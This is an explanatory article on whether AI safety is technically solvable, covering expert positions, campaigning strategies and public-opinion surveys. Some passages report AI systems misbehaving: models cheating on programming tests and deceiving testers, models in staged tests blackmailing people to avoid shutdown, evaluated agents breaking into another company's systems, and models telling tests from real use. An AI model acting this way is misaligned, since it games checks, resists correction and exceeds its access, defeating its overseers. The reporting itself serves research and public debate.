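# Public and expert beliefs about whether AI safety is technically solvable

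## What it means to say that AI safety is solvable

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its central technical problem is how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to correct or stop them when they don't. Researchers disagree about how close they are to solving this problem, and pollsters have begun asking the public versions of the same question. The two sets of answers are hard to compare because "AI safety is solvable" can mean at least four things, and a person can believe one of them without believing the rest.

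### Why the problem exists

Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote. If a payroll program applies the wrong tax rate, someone can find the line containing that rate and correct it. The models behind chatbots are trained instead. A developer starts with a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and has it predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. Further training then rewards the kinds of output the developer wants and penalises the kinds it doesn't. The result is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, with no line that reads "be polite" or "refuse to help build a bomb", though the model may well do both.

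So developers choose the training data and the rewards, but they don't choose each behaviour. They have to test for it, and a test covers only the situations somebody thought of. Researchers once trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nothing in its behaviour during training would have told an observer whether it had learned "get the coin" or "go over there". For a system that handles millions of people's requests, the list of untested situations is endless for practical purposes. (Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence than it sounds.)

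*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, an essay from an online forum, argues that researchers understand the training procedure and the general design of the network, but not the specific algorithms that the finished model runs. One commenter replied that developers can still steer a model fairly predictably by choosing its training data, just as engineers control rocket exhaust by designing the rocket, even though nobody can steer the exhaust after ignition. The commenter noted that models that play chess well have had plenty of chess in their training data. Another reader answered that people tolerate half-understood things, such as new drugs and crop varieties, because they can limit the danger. A drug harms only those who take it, and a new crop won't resist attempts to control it, but the reader argued that the danger from an AI system smarter than its overseers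 might have no such limit.

These people mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how reassuring it is to be able to steer an AI system without being able to interpret it. That disagreement alone could lead two well-informed people to opposite answers about whether AI safety is solvable.

### Alignment, control and losing control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. Reliable control is the ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system dependably, including in situations nobody tested. The two overlap, but it is possible to have either without the other. A company might control a model whose goals it distrusts by denying it internet access and having a human approve each action, for as long as those restrictions hold. A well-aligned system can still malfunction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation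 Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions might still occasionally happen in a world that had solved alignment, since they are hard to rule out in advance. Solving alignment would therefore perhaps get people most of the way to reliable control, but not all the way.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, but official definitions vary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, uses the term in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) for any case in which people can't dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Read literally, this definition covers an agent whose off switch works nine times in ten, even if the agent never does any damage.

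Stix and colleagues collected other definitions of loss of control that use different thresholds. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, requires "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that deviate from rules their operators set.

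Stix and colleagues found no agreed meaning of "loss of control", so they took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them along two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then grouped the scenarios into three bands with deliberately loose boundaries. "Deviation" is trouble that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. These bands are useful for interpreting polls, because someone who says that loss of control is likely may be picturing anything from an AI office assistant deleting the wrong files to human extinction.

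### Four claims behind one word

The table sets out what "solvable" can mean, with an invented survey question that would roughly capture each claim.

| Claim | What the person believes | A question that would capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved now | Methods for reliable control already exist | Do developers know today how to keep AI systems under control? |
| Solvable in time | Researchers will find such methods before AI systems are powerful enough to need them | Will researchers learn to control very powerful AI before companies build it? |
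| Solvable in principle | Such methods could exist, whether or not anyone finds them | Is it possible at all to control AI that is much smarter than people? |
| Will in fact be solved | Researchers will find the methods, and companies will use them | Will people keep very powerful AI under control? |

"Solvable in principle" is a weak claim because it sets no deadline, so a person can accept it and still expect disaster. "Solvable in time" is a claim about how fast safety research advances relative to AI capabilities. Someone who expects reliable methods in thirty years and vastly superhuman systems in ten should accept the first claim and reject the second. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, takes roughly this position. It calls alignment a solvable problem "if we get our act together", but describes the existing research as "very much not on track", with far fewer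 people working on it than outsiders suppose.

The two speeds also explain how alignment can improve while the overall situation gets worse. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short post setting out its author's intuitions, says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes that greater capability brings. A person who holds that view would truthfully tell a pollster that alignment is improving, and it would be a mistake to count that answer as optimism.

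Whether the problem will be solved also depends on companies and governments. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, Stuart Russell, a prominent professor of AI, says he thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. The same article quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could together reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

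Part of what Greenblatt describes is perceived tractability, meaning how much a person thinks further technical work would improve the chance of reliable control. This differs from optimism, because a person can think the odds are poor and still believe that every extra researcher helps a lot. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025, seems to think the odds are good and that extra researchers add nothing. He told Transformer there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, because he expects current strategies to be enough.

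Some critics reject the technical framing of AI safety. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to the breach. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of model alignment, and so made company misconduct look like "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". They want to rely more on established corporate liability. The disagreement is probably narrower than their paper suggests, since the panel itself gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The objection still matters for interpreting surveys, because a respondent who says AI safety is solvable may be thinking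 of lawsuits and competent security teams rather than scientific discovery.

### Which systems the claim is about

Each of these claims also depends on which AI system it refers to. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, wrote in an essay that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". The essay's title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, refers to the systems that come after them.

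Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the same company, spelled out a similar position in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. It is a good example of how the claims separate in one person's head:

- About the models of the day he was encouraged. Fairly simple changes to training had proved very effective at steering them, and newer models scored better than older ones when automated auditors tried to provoke bad behaviour. (This was some months before the Hugging Face breach.)
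- He called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, many current methods will no longer work the same way. For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, he called alignment "an unsolved problem".
- He nonetheless thought the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His route doesn't require anyone to align a superintelligence directly. Developers need only build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that model can work on the rest. Human researchers could check its work, since the work is in their own field.
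- On timing he promised nothing. AI is starting to automate AI research, capabilities might then improve much faster, and there might not be much time left.

Even "solvable in principle" is conditional in this argument. Leike claims that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with human-level research ability could work it out too.

A commenter on the post argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas automated researchers built from one model, or from a few closely related ones, would tend to share their mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them. A reader persuaded by this could accept everything Leike wrote about current models and still doubt that his approach will succeed in time.

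In a yes-or-no poll, Leike would answer "no" to "Is alignment solved?" and something close to "yes" to "Is alignment solvable?", so a newspaper could describe him as either a pessimist or an optimist about alignment, depending on which answer it reported.

### Who counts as an expert

An AI researcher is someone who publishes or works in machine learning. This includes people who design chips for neural networks or train models to read X-rays, some of whom may never have worked on alignment. A safety researcher is an AI researcher whose main work is alignment, control or the evaluation of dangerous behaviour.

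Safety researchers know the methods best, but people who think a problem is imaginary or hopeless don't usually choose to work on it. Some also leave when their views change. A survey that finds safety researchers through their current employers would miss Garriga-Alonso, who left because he came to think that current strategies will be enough. AI researchers at large are less subject to this selection, but they know less about safety on average, and many have careers that depend on AI development going ahead. Neither group is neutral, so a headline about what "AI experts" believe is hard to interpret without knowing which group answered.

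### How to read a survey figure

Some of the difficulty in comparing the public with experts is ordinary survey craft. The numbers in the examples below are made up.

Poll results have a margin of error because pollsters question a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gave some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, gives a margin of about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people split evenly. The margin is larger for subgroups, at about 6 points for 250 people and 7 for 200. A difference between two groups carries the uncertainty of both, so a gap of six points between 1,000 members of the public and 200 researchers could easily be chance. The formula also assumes that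 everyone had an equal chance of selection, but many online polls recruit from panels of volunteers, and often only a minority of the people invited to expert surveys respond. The margin doesn't include the errors this can cause.

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. Suppose graduates make up 40% of adults but 60% of the people who answered. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everybody else as one and a half. If half of the graduates and 30% of the others think AI is controllable, the raw figure is 42% and the weighted figure is 38%. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster measured. If people who worry about AI are more likely to take surveys about AI, adjusting for education won't remove that bias. Weighting also makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because some answers count for more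 than others.

The form of the question also affects survey results. Many surveys ask people to rate a statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a report that "45% agree" usually combines those who somewhat agree with those who strongly agree. If 40% somewhat agree and 5% strongly agree, support is much weaker than if those figures were reversed. Respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, especially when they have no settled view, and few people have a settled view on the alignment of superintelligence. Most people in the same sample might therefore agree that "scientists will find a way to control AI" and most might also agree that "AI will become impossible to control". Careful pollsters show each half of the sample only one of the statements, or make people choose between the two.

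How researchers handle "don't know" answers can change what a survey appears to show. If 40% of respondents say yes, 25% say no and 35% aren't sure, a researcher can truthfully report either that most people did not say yes or that 62% of those with an opinion did. When a survey leaves out the "don't know" option, many unsure respondents choose the midpoint of the scale or mild agreement. A public survey without the option and an expert survey with it can therefore show a gap that comes entirely from the difference in questionnaires.

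Dreksler and colleagues warn that a funder with an agenda can publish the convenient results and withhold the others, and that question writers can slant questions without meaning to. They advise reading the question wording and results directly rather than relying on an article's account of them.

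## Four views of the gap and what should follow from it

People who campaign on AI, build it or criticise it have drawn four different lessons from the gap between public and expert opinion. Some think the public wrongly assumes that engineers understand AI systems, and would demand strict limits if it knew better. Others think the public already doubts that anyone can control AI, and that only political action is missing. Some safety researchers say the problem is hard but tractable. Many academics think the question of technical solvability distracts from harm AI already does. The camps are loose, and people in one often borrow evidence from another.

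### People assume that somebody understands AI

The forum essay *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* is mainly about public opinion. Its author supposes that most people know little about AI except that it is software, which they think of as something a person wrote. They therefore assume that somebody knows why a chatbot does what it does and would presumably notice if it were about to go catastrophically wrong. Few people would put this assumption into words, but the author thinks it keeps their worry down. Polls show concern about AI even so. If people learned that nobody has this understanding, the author expects they would be much more concerned, creating political support that campaigners for regulation could use.

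The author admits to having no hard data and relies on online comments, in which people write that a chatbot has been "programmed to" do something, and on conversations with people who take no interest in technology. Several readers who explain AI risk to outsiders had encountered the same surprise. Others thought the author overestimated how much the public theorizes about software. One reader has a relative whose customers don't know what a file is, though some of them have attached files to emails. A software developer pointed out that, to ordinary users, software mostly does what they expect and sometimes breaks for no reason. Such people may never have believed that code is orderly and fully understood, so a slogan about "black boxes" would have no such belief to overturn. The author replied that people with no picture of AI apply their picture of software to it, including the idea that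 somebody wrote it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a far more drastic argument from the same facts in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted", which a Lawfare article on the book gives as one of their core reasons for thinking superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, adds that AI systems violate many of the assumptions people usually make about human inventions. The prediction in the title applies only to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so a reader could accept it and still think the problem solvable in principle.

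According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI also thinks the public is sick of carefully tested, hedged messages and might be ready to "rise up against AI" if someone put the case plainly. More moderate advocates expect caution to keep academia, industry and government willing to talk to them. The reviewer noted that each side sincerely believes its position and also happens to believe that its own message is the better publicity. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes Yudkowsky as accepting that bluntness might put some people off, but saying that someone has to describe what is happening and "then see how the world responds".

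ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, has turned this into a programme. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which it published, has two steps: design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone who has a part in the democratic process and convince them to take a stand. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour defend the approach most fully in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They argue that governments will be tempted by half-measures because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages. In their view, governments will give these up only if they are pressed from many directions at once, by people who know specifically about the risk of extinction. They consider a vague dislike of AI insufficient and sometimes harmful.

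Miotti and colleagues blame the public's ignorance on experts who worry in private but say little in public. ControlAI has held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard anyone explain the risk, and it finds that one honest conversation is often enough to persuade someone. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, accuses other policy organisations of acting as if the main obstacle were persuading people, when most people haven't heard about the risk. In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings. ControlAI puts its chance of achieving a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million.

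The Canadian result is good evidence that lawmakers will listen. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of a ban, since signing a statement carries little risk for them and the figures come from a group that is asking for money. The forum essay describes a false belief that campaigners must correct. In ControlAI's account, people's instincts were already sound, since Miotti and colleagues report that most people find it intuitive, as soon as someone raises the subject, that you can't control something so powerful when you don't understand it.

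### The public already wants action

ControlAI's own polling supports the next argument against the group. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from a survey with the polling company YouGov, reports that 60% of British adults supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Yet the group's later report on its work in 2025 describes most of the public as "still in the dark" about the danger. If most Britons supported such a prohibition while still unaware of the danger, ignorance can't be the whole reason Britain doesn't have one.

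People who hold this view think the public is, if anything, more doubtful than AI researchers that anyone can control AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a critic of extinction-led campaigning, cites polling in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers and 84% worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. The critic asks whether intermittent political pressure can last long enough to produce effective safeguards.

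That distrust may matter more than any missing fact. Perceived efficacy is a person's belief that an action would work and that they or their government could take it. Someone who wants a strict regulator but thinks ministers are on the industry's side is already concerned but has very little perceived efficacy. Hearing that engineers don't understand their own models would increase only the concern. The post also casts doubt on opening with extinction, citing a British experiment from 2026 in which extinction did the least of several AI harms to make people willing to act. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on that risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

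The claim that the public already wants action has a serious weakness. People who support regulation when a pollster brings it up may hardly think about AI otherwise, and politicians can safely ignore an opinion that 89% of voters hold if none of them votes on it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from mid-2026, notes that AI sat near 1% in Gallup's open question about America's most important problem, although its author thinks this is rising fast.

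The post comes from someone who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, and who warns readers to discount the argument accordingly. Its main claim is that good safety measures exist but nobody enforces them. For example, experts have long advocated screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the American government's AI plan mentions it, but it still isn't mandatory. The rating organisation SaferAI has never scored an AI company's safety practices above 35%, and a company that adopted every best practice found across the industry would score 59%. The post also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to think that resolving misalignment would take some fundamental insight. He now sees a list of about 40 things, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will do.

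The author attributes the lack of political will to ignorance among officials. At least a third of the policymakers the author has met in international forums have not reached even the lowest level of awareness. People in these meetings tacitly assume that those building AI know how to make it safe, which is the same assumption the other forum essay attributes to the general public. The remedy differs because the author wants to reach between 100 and 1,000 influential people, and what everyone else thinks hardly matters for that purpose.

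### The problem is hard, and work on it pays

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that alignment is solvable but not solved, based partly on Anthropic's experience in 2025. AI companies were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests and deceived their testers. In staged scenarios, most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". His team then made training examples and practice scenarios aimed at this kind of behaviour, and its rate in Anthropic's tests fell to roughly zero from the model released that September onwards.

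If much of alignment is like this, people ought to see it as highly tractable, because a modest amount of work produced a large, measurable improvement. But the same post also reports that Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve human oversight of tasks whose results are hard to grade, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. Effort helped where researchers could recognise the bad behaviour when they saw it, but hasn't yet helped where they can't, and Leike expects that they normally won't be able to once models are superhuman.

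In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates the chance that AI systems take over in each of five situations, shown in the last column. The situations differ in how hard the world is trying to prevent this and how much time that leaves for safety work. Greenblatt's figures for Plans B and C are taken from a table by Charbel-Raphael, a writer on the Alignment Forum.

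| Plan | Who is trying | Time for safety work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little support | Very little | 45% |
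| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of | 75% |

These are one forecaster's judgments, so the pattern across plans deserves more attention than the exact values. Most of the reduction in risk comes from improving on the weakest plans. Moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 percentage points of risk and moving from D to C removes another 25, while moving from B to A removes only 6. Charbel-Raphael's table also gives Plan D a 45% chance of happening and Plan A only 5%. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which puts much of the responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses the same estimates to argue for lobbying governments. The two positions differ more on whose effort anyone can realistically increase than on how effort affects risk.

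Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. According to the post, his 2026 estimates put the risk at 19% under Plan A and about 45% under Plan D, so the best available effort would remove 58% of the risk, down from 84% in his earlier estimates. He revised them around the time of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario he co-wrote, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if they hadn't acted.

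Some people who are encouraged by recent progress expect more effort to reduce the risk by less. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. A 5% chance of extinction is still enormous, but on his estimate further alignment work could reduce the risk by at most eight percentage points, whereas the risks under Greenblatt's plans differ by dozens.

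In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), AI professor Stuart Russell says that Yudkowsky and Soares see no way to build a safe superintelligence. He thinks there is a way, but calls it "long, narrow, difficult" and "not the path we're following". He also differs from Leike, who expects to get there by steadily improving the kind of model companies already build. Russell works on systems designed to accept being switched off, and would like computer chips that check whether software is safe before running it.

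Russell's argument for regulation has two parts, one about incentives and one about standards:

- The head of a large AI company, whom he doesn't name, told him that no firm can leave the race and that only a government could stop it. That executive expected governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.
- If society accepts a chance of one in ten million per year of a nuclear meltdown, Russell reasons, it should accept at most something between one in 100 million and one in a billion for extinction. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. (The odds of disaster that company heads have given in public, between 10% and 25% in the same interview, would imply a multiple of at least ten million.)

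A company under competitive pressure won't close a gap of that size voluntarily, even if it knows how. Russell, quoted in TIME's profile *Stuart Russell*, also thinks it increasingly likely that general-purpose AI will arrive before anyone has worked out how to make it safe.

None of these researchers is mainly writing about public opinion, but their position suggests what to tell people. If Leike and Greenblatt are right, it is both accurate and useful to say that the outcome depends a great deal on how hard people try. Telling people that the problem is solved, or that it is hopeless, would remove the reason to fund research. Calling it solved would also remove the reason to regulate, while calling it hopeless would perhaps still leave a reason for a ban.

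### Solvability is the wrong question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the sceptical position its usual name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can remain in control of it without technical breakthroughs. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) adopt the phrase in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, and only 3% gave answers about existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all much more common answers.

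O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public differed about AI's benefits but chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They had expected the two groups to hold markedly different opinions. They think the important gap is between a few powerful voices, who make extreme promises and threats, and nearly everybody else. They want policymakers and researchers to work on the risks that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones, and they worry that the present debate discourages the public from taking part.

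This position doesn't depend on AI being weak. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly could still put people out of work, flood an election with falsehoods or make a handful of companies more powerful, if its developer wanted that. Reliable control would then solve the developer's problem but leave most of the public's concerns unaddressed.

The 3% figure supports less than O'Donovan and colleagues claim. A researcher can name misuse as the biggest worry without believing that AI is easy to control, or even that extinction is unlikely. They also counted "alignment and control" as a separate category, which accounted for another 4% of answers. They did the fieldwork in the summer of 2024, two years before the Hugging Face breach, which was a present harm and, in the UN panel's interpretation, also a loss of control.

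The complaint about distraction predates the survey. In early 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to a different survey, which had asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, called such vague notions a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part, partly because some questions required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at everything. Katja Grace, who led that survey, answered that the concerns add up, since each is a further reason to be careful.

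Whether she is right depends on whether political attention is a fixed quantity. *AGI Hype*, another forum essay, assumes that it more or less is, so that effort spent on existential danger leaves less for intellectual property, algorithmic transparency and the concentration of power. The essay argues that this suits the AI industry, which also uses grand claims about its products to raise money. Miotti and colleagues make nearly the opposite accusation, that AI companies avoid the word "extinction" and prefer to talk about milder risks. Companies could be doing both, if they talk up the power of their products when speaking to investors and play down the danger when speaking to legislators. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* makes the sceptical case more generously, describing people who worry about AI risk as well-meaning experts who rely on flimsy evidence that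 superintelligence is coming.

### Where they part

The claims about public belief are less contradictory than they look, because a person can assume that engineers understand AI and also distrust the companies that employ them. A poll showing that most people expect AI to escape control therefore doesn't refute the forum essay's claim about who understands the technology, which could be tested only by asking people about that.

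The camps disagree more about what experts believe, partly because they mean different people by "experts". ControlAI quotes scientists and company heads who have warned of extinction. Leike and Greenblatt speak for people who work on alignment every day. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed anyone who had recently published in the main AI categories of a large research archive, including social scientists who study AI.

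The four views clash most directly over whether the public or specialists are more confident that AI can be controlled. Those who want to enlighten the public are assuming that it is falsely reassured, and so more confident than specialists. The view that only politics is missing requires the public to be at least as doubtful as specialists. The other two views are compatible with either result.

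The camps also disagree about how such beliefs lead to demands for policy. ControlAI expects people who grasp that nobody can control superintelligence to demand a ban. Greenblatt's numbers suggest that people would also have reason to pay for research if they believed it worked. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* implies that the demand already exists but doesn't reach government. O'Donovan and colleagues base the case for regulation on harms people can already see, so people can support it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

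Finally, they disagree about what happens when you tell people that the problem is hard. Miotti and colleagues think a single honest conversation is often enough to persuade a lawmaker, although they expect an ordinary person to need at least seven to ten exposures to remember a message. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a less hopeful view of single conversations, citing a study in which ten-minute doorstep talks shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". It also discusses an objection from the writer Richard Ngo, who argues that alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, as when people worried about AI responded by founding new AI companies, including OpenAI.

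## What the public believes about controlling AI

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 American adults how much they agreed with the statement "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems." This is the survey question that comes closest to asking whether AI safety is solvable. They ran the survey between May and July 2023 for Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people perceive AI systems, especially ones that might be conscious.

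Agreeing with the sentence means forecasting how the world as a whole will handle AI. Respondents should disagree if they expect excellent engineering but reckless management, or if they think the right methods will arrive too late. The sentence gives no date, and "powerful" could mean next year's chatbot or a superintelligence. Agreement is closest to a belief that the problem will be solved, which is quite different from a belief about what engineers know how to do.

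Any percentage from this item probably overstates the public's confidence. Pauketat and colleagues counted agreement only among people who had an opinion, and the agree-or-disagree format encourages agreement. They also built an index of perceived existential risk by averaging the item's reversed scores with agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. The statement about importance fits badly with the others, because someone who thinks people can control AI, and that doing so is therefore well worth the effort, gets a higher risk score than someone equally confident who has never thought about safety.

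### How many trust AI's creators to keep control

A shorter summary with the same main title, Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, omits the sentence about humanity. It leads with a related question from the same survey, which asked whether respondents trusted an AI's creators to control "all current and future versions" of it. Given the options yes, no and not sure, 27% answered yes.

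The summary's breakdown contains a mistake. It says 27% of Americans trust the creators, 26% do not and 27% are not sure, which adds up to only 80%. The share who do not trust them could therefore be about a quarter or much higher.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to work out which. It reanalysed the same answers, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, so the average answer is 4 + 3 × (share saying yes − share saying no). The paper gives an average of 4.84 for the creators question, which can't be right, because if 27% said yes and nobody said no, the average would be only 4.81. The same figure appears beside a question about governments, where it fits the other figures, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row.

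Bullock and colleagues also averaged three questions about the AI industry, including this one, and got 3.34. The other two averaged 3.42 and 3.19, so this one must have averaged about 3.41 (3 × 3.34 − 3.42 − 3.19). By the formula, "no" was then about 20 points ahead of "yes". The corrected result is 27% yes, 27% not sure and about 46% no, which is also the figure that brings the summary's split to 100%. Among those who answered yes or no, 63% did not trust an AI's creators to keep control of it.

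A yes is very hard to justify because the question covers every version of the AI that will ever exist. Even Jan Leike, who thinks alignment looks solvable and is encouraged by current models, could hardly answer yes. A respondent might also say no because other people can copy and alter a model after its release, or because no manufacturer can vouch for all its future products.

There is no trend to report because Pauketat and colleagues planned the safety questions as a one-time supplement to Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. According to the project's home page, the institute began the main survey in 2021 and intends to repeat it periodically, but it is mostly about the moral standing of AI. The best public data on beliefs about control therefore date from a few months after ChatGPT's release, before most people had heard of AI agents.

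### Distrust of companies and doubt about engineering

The same respondents also said whether they trusted the creators of large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to "put safety over profits": 23% said yes, 29% weren't sure and 49% said no. These answers are almost identical to those on the previous question, although that one was about ability and this one was about motives. It seems more likely that many people answered both based on whether they trust AI companies than that they had separate doubts that happened to be equally common.

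The correlations in Bullock and colleagues' paper support this suspicion. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other. Trust in the AI industry had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in governments, but only −0.39 with perceived risk from AI. So people's trust in governments predicted their trust in AI companies better than how dangerous they thought AI was. Some of this comes from the format, because respondents rated companies and governments in the same list on the same slider. But general trust in institutions probably explains a good part of the 27%.

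People who came across AI more often, either directly or in news and stories, trusted the industry more (a correlation of 0.41) but saw only slightly less risk (−0.11). A more recent Rutgers survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fits this pattern, reporting that 48% of people who use AI daily are worried about it.

Pauketat and colleagues also asked how much people trusted different parts of an AI system. They found some trust in the engineers, the training data and the algorithm, and low trust in governments. This makes it harder to read the 46% as a judgment on the state of alignment research. If people had meant that the engineers don't know what they are doing, trust in engineers should have been lower.

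Americans surveyed in 2023 trusted governments less than companies, scoring them 3.09 out of 7 against 3.42. Yet when asked whether governments "have the power to regulate the development of AI", more respondents said yes than no, by about 28 percentage points as estimated from that question's average of 4.84. Many apparently believed that their government could act on AI but did not trust it.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults published on September 30, found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. These answers don't measure what people think of the technical problem, since a person could believe that alignment is entirely solved and still distrust the executives who decide what to align the models to.

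### Expecting to lose control

Polls that ask people to predict loss of control over AI don't require them to rate anybody's character. In late 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 63% of Americans thought such a loss was likely. This is the most direct evidence that the public is pessimistic about the outcome.

The answer is less informative about how bad people expect the outcome to be, or when they expect it. Some respondents may have pictured a brief malfunction and others extinction, and "likely" can refer to next year or the next century. The answer also does not show whether control is technically possible, since careless companies could lose control of systems that careful ones would have kept under control.

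A poll that September happened to produce the same figure, and the two are easy to confuse. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, reports an online poll of 2,000 adults. Asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gave two examples: developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which a person would do with AI's help, and blackmailing users, which AI models have done on their own in laboratory tests. People worried only about terrorists and people worried only about AI acting on its own would both say yes. The 17% who said no may be the more surprising result, since almost any technology "could be used" dangerously.

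The 2023 survey gives a better idea of how severe people expect the harm to be. Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and Bullock and colleagues report the averages:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 |
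| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people | 5.07 |

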